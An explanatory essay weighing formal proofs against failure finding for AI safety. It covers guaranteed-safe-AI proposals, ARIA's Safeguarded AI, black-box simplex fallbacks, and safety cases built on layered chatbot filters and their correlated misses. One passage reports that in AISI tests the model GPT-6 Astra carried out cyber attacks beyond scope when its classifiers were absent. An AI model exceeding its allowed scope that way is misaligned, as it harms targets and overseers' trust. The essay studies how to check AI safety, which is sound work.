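Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their proof covered only bugs in the code. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

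He also thinks the most serious threats are too complicated to model. He argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

Nora Ammann, who also worked on the 2024 paper, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be accurate without being precise. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, she suggests checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If none of them could help the virus enter a cell, it is safe in this respect. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is the usual drawback of over-approximation.

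This answers the claim that only a full simulation would be enough. But the check covers infection, not every kind of harm, and it works only if the protein model never misses a dangerous interaction. Ammann acknowledges that her wider plan for biological defence is beyond current capabilities.

Dickson also describes the proposal as promising failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe calls this unfair because a specification can itself allow a small probability of harm. People still disagree about whether the proposal is feasible. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls the biology that such proofs would require "wildly past the state of the art". In a comment on Ammann's reply, someone who had attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted dismissed the agenda as "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair to a proposal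 less than a year old.

The main attempt at a demonstration is Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple started at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its goals have since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose AI had improved so quickly that funding a specialised team to build AI for the programme no longer seemed worthwhile. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids.

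Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), adds that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verifiers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on verification tools and, initially, cybersecurity. Neither change is an admission that the critics were right about feasibility, but Hatfield-Dodds already liked the verified software part of the agenda, though he doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

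### The case from software practice

O'Hearn bases his case for failure finding on ordinary programs. Large codebases change every day, and nobody has a complete specification for most of them. Developers fix far more of the bugs a tool reports if the reports are accurate and arrive during code review. A tool can also skip difficult parts of a program, because each real bug is worth reporting even if the tool misses others. Bruni and colleagues agree that this makes incorrectness logic useful for code review.

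A failure can be replayed in a neural network with fixed weights and arithmetic, just as it can in a program. Other parts of O'Hearn's case apply to networks only by analogy. Pulse-X can summarise one procedure and reuse the summary at every call, but a network has no procedures with separate purposes. Almost everyone agrees that a crash is a failure, but people have to argue about whether a chatbot's answer is one. A company can usually fix a missed crash after release, but it may not be able to fix the failures that worry Dalrymple and colleagues.

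### Does an adequate specification exist?

Finding failures and proving their absence both require a specification, but a proof needs a much more complete one. A failure finder's specification needs to cover only some of the unacceptable outcomes, as long as everything it describes is unacceptable, so an under-approximation is enough. A verifier's specification must include every unacceptable outcome, so it needs to be an over-approximation.

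If a machine that makes DNA produces the smallpox genome, that is enough to identify a failure. A proof of safety needs a rule that also excludes dangerous sequences nobody has thought of. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the 2024 paper, suggests in a comment on Ammann's reply that a safety board could approve a list of sequences and the machine could refuse everything else. This makes the specification simple, but the machine can't produce a harmless new sequence until the board approves it.

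No such list seems possible for a chatbot. Readers can agree that working instructions for a nerve agent are harmful without defining harm in general, but a proof would need a formal description that covers every harmful answer and still permits useful ones. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss using measurable substitutes for harm, but warn that a substitute may stop matching what people mean by harm once an AI optimises for it. Ammann concedes that formally specifying safety for a chatbot seems intractable. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks. Proofs may suit power grids and DNA machines, but for chatbots, looking for failures currently has no real alternative.

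### Are missed failures tolerable?

The best argument for proofs is that a failure might be irreversible. Failure finding improves a system by discovering what goes wrong, which doesn't help if the first failure anyone notices is a catastrophe. Xie and colleagues made a similar point about ordinary software in 2005.

But a proof may be impossible even when one is needed. The commenter on Ammann's reply who called the agenda "vaporware" also complains that advocates describe well-understood, closed systems when they discuss feasibility, but much more general AI when they discuss why guarantees matter.

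A valid proof can also guarantee very little if the world model is slightly unreliable. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will really be safe with probability at least

```
(1 − ε)ⁿ
```

With ε at 0.1%, this guarantees about a 90% chance of safety over 100 steps but only about 37% over 1,000.

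Ammann addresses the difficulty of long-term guarantees with black-box simplex, an arrangement in which a simple backup controller can take over from the advanced one. The verifier only has to show that the backup could still recover a few steps from now. Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 10 metres per step, and its backup brakes need 40 metres to stop it. At 70 metres from the wall, two more steps would leave 50 metres, so the advanced controller can continue. At 50 metres, two more steps would leave only 30, so the backup takes over and brakes.

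This avoids having to prove anything about the entire journey. It still depends on the stopping distance, which would be longer on ice, and it works only for harms that have a safe fallback, such as stopping the car. Publishing a dangerous recipe has no such fallback because it can't be undone.

### Can anyone repair a failure once they find it?

Dalrymple and colleagues write that when testing finds unsafe behaviour, a developer can fix it or decide to halt training and deployment. Fixing an ordinary program may take one line of code. Expecting such an easy fix for trained behaviour is too optimistic. Go programs, for example, kept losing to variations of the same attack.

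Finding a real failure is still useful when developers can't train it away, because they can add a rule to the software around the model, take away one of its tools or cancel its release. However, fixing failures one by one is less likely to make a learned system safe than to make conventional code safe.

Under the three-part proposal, a verifier that checks each output can keep working after the network is retrained, whereas a proof about the old network's weights no longer applies. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this to reduce costs over time, because developers could reuse the specification and the world model. Engineers can also correct a mistaken assumption in the world model directly, which they can't do with a behaviour spread across millions of weights.

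### Does the number found tell us how many are left?

A search may find many failures because the system has many or because the search is effective. We can use the number found to estimate how many remain only if we know something about how the search works.

One method comes from ecology. To estimate how many fish are in a lake, researchers mark the fish from one catch and count how many marked ones turn up in the next. We can try this with the bugs that Infer and Pulse-X found in OpenSSL 1.0.1h and developers later fixed:

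1. Infer found 39, Pulse-X found 19, and 8 were the same.
2. Infer therefore found 8 of Pulse-X's 19 bugs, or 42%.
3. If Infer found 42% of all such bugs, there were about 39 ÷ 0.42, or 93.
4. The two tools found 50 different bugs between them, so about 43 would remain.

The calculation assumes that the tools search independently and all bugs are equally easy to find. Pulse-X uses Infer's method for computing summaries, so the two tools probably find more of the same bugs than independent tools would, which makes the estimate of 93 too low. The estimate also leaves out bugs that neither tool can detect, such as infinite loops. People who test language models often try similar attacks, so the same method would probably underestimate a model's remaining failures too.

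Random sampling supports firmer conclusions, but only about conditions like those in the sample. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. A car with exactly that failure rate would still have about a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure, so their estimate is slightly generous. They warn that the result may stop applying if other drivers start behaving more aggressively around such cars.

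Their level 8 verifiers would address the problem more directly by measuring what the search hasn't covered. A tool might prove that a network is safe on 95% of its possible inputs. Engineers would then know to look in the other 5%, though not whether it contains a failure or how often those inputs occur in practice. None of the reports from RacerD, Pulse-X or Pulse Infinite shows what the search hasn't covered.

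### Methods that can give either verdict

A single analysis can end in either a proof or a refutation. The standard engine of the Horn clause solver Eldarica, for example, refines its over-approximation whenever a suspected failure turns out not to be real.

The earlier loop starts at x = 0 and adds 2 each round, and an interval analysis raises a false alarm about an error at x = 243. A search for a real run to the error fails, because x goes from 242 to 244. The analysis can then add "x is even" to its description. This is true at the start and stays true after every round, so x can never be 243 and the program is safe. If the loop added 1 instead, the search would find a real run to the error after 243 rounds.

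The alternation may never end for programs in general, though branch and bound does end in principle for ReLU networks. The ARIA programme plans a similar approach for harder systems. According to Ammann, the programme's tools should keep the counterexamples to failed safety certificates and use them in the next round of the search.

In Bruni and colleagues' local completeness logic, a single triple can either reveal a bug or prove that there is none. The logic works with a chosen kind of over-approximation, such as intervals. In a triple `[p] c [q]`, every state in q must be reachable from p, as in incorrectness logic. But q must also have the same over-approximation as the full set of reachable states, which limits the states q can leave out.

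The logic also requires the analysis to be locally complete, meaning that for these particular inputs, it is as precise as running the program exactly and over-approximating only the final result. Here is how this works with intervals for the absolute-value program, the inputs 0, 3 and 7, and the specification x > 0:

1. Replace the inputs with the interval from 0 to 7. None of the inputs is negative, and neither is anything else in the interval, so the test `x < 0` causes no loss of precision.
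2. Run the program. The results are 0, 3 and 7, and their interval is again 0 to 7.
3. Drop 3 if convenient, because 0 and 7 alone have the same interval. Keep 0, because without it the interval would change.
4. Compare the remaining results with the specification. Since 0 is reachable and isn't positive, the error is real.

Incorrectness logic would also allow a proof to drop 0 and keep only 7, which would hide the error. If the inputs were 2, 3 and 7, the same steps would leave 2 and 7. The interval from 2 to 7 contains only positive numbers, so this would prove the program correct. The method requires a specification that an interval can express exactly, which for whole numbers includes "greater than 0" but excludes "not 0".

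The interval analysis isn't locally complete for the inputs −7 and 7, which cause a false alarm, so the logic provides no triple. One solution is to analyse them separately. Each gives exactly 7, which proves the program correct for both.

Combining the two proofs into one about the interval from −7 to 7 would be a mistake, since that interval includes 0. *The Program Logic of Abstract Interpretation* (Baldan, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule that allows such combinations only when they don't fill a gap of this kind. The paper's logic includes both Hoare logic and incorrectness logic as special cases.

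It is unclear how well these methods would work for large neural networks. Bruni and colleagues point out that intervals give an exact range for a single ReLU, but the proof can still fail at the test inside it. With the inputs −1 and 1, only 1 passes the test `x ≥ 0`, but the interval from −1 to 1 also contains 0, which passes too. Separating positive from negative inputs fixes this for one ReLU, but separating them for hundreds could produce as many cases as an exact solver has to handle.

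### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to provide one, supported by empirical evidence, theoretical evidence or both. The developer has to state the assumptions behind the argument, so a regulator can challenge them.

For example, a developer might use two filters to block dangerous requests to a chatbot. Tests indicate that each filter misses 1 in 1,000 of these requests. If the filters fail independently, it follows mathematically that both will miss about 1 in a million. The developer might also prove that the surrounding software never sends a request to the model without passing it through both filters.

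If the developer's argument includes the claim that a filter blocks every dangerous request, one verified failure refutes that claim. A claim about a rate is harder to refute. One miss in 1,000 random requests would be strong evidence against a claimed rate of 1 in a million, but a miss that an attacker found after a long search might be consistent with that rate.

Failures can also refute the assumption used to combine test results. Suppose tests show that two filters each miss 1 in 1,000 of the requests they should block, and the developer assumes the filters are independent and claims that together they miss 1 in a million. Testers then collect 1,000 requests that the first filter missed. If the filters were independent, the second would miss about 1 of them. If it misses 200, the combined rate is 1 in 5,000, which is 200 times worse than claimed, even though both original test results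 were correct. The developer then has to weaken the claim, add another defence or stop the deployment.

A failure refutes a claim only if it occurs under the conditions that the claim covers, as in O'Hearn's principle of denial. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra carried out its attacks without its cyber classifiers. The attacks therefore count against a claim that the model stays within scope by itself, but they don't refute a claim that the classifiers would stop it.

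Failures are also easier than proofs for an outsider to check. Dickson asks how anyone can know that a machine is the one a proof describes, with the same circuits and no hidden backdoor. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication in reply, but accepts that the hardware must also be trustworthy. Someone with a repeatable counterexample can try it on the machine. If the machine fails, the safety claim is false for that machine, whether or not the proof describes it.
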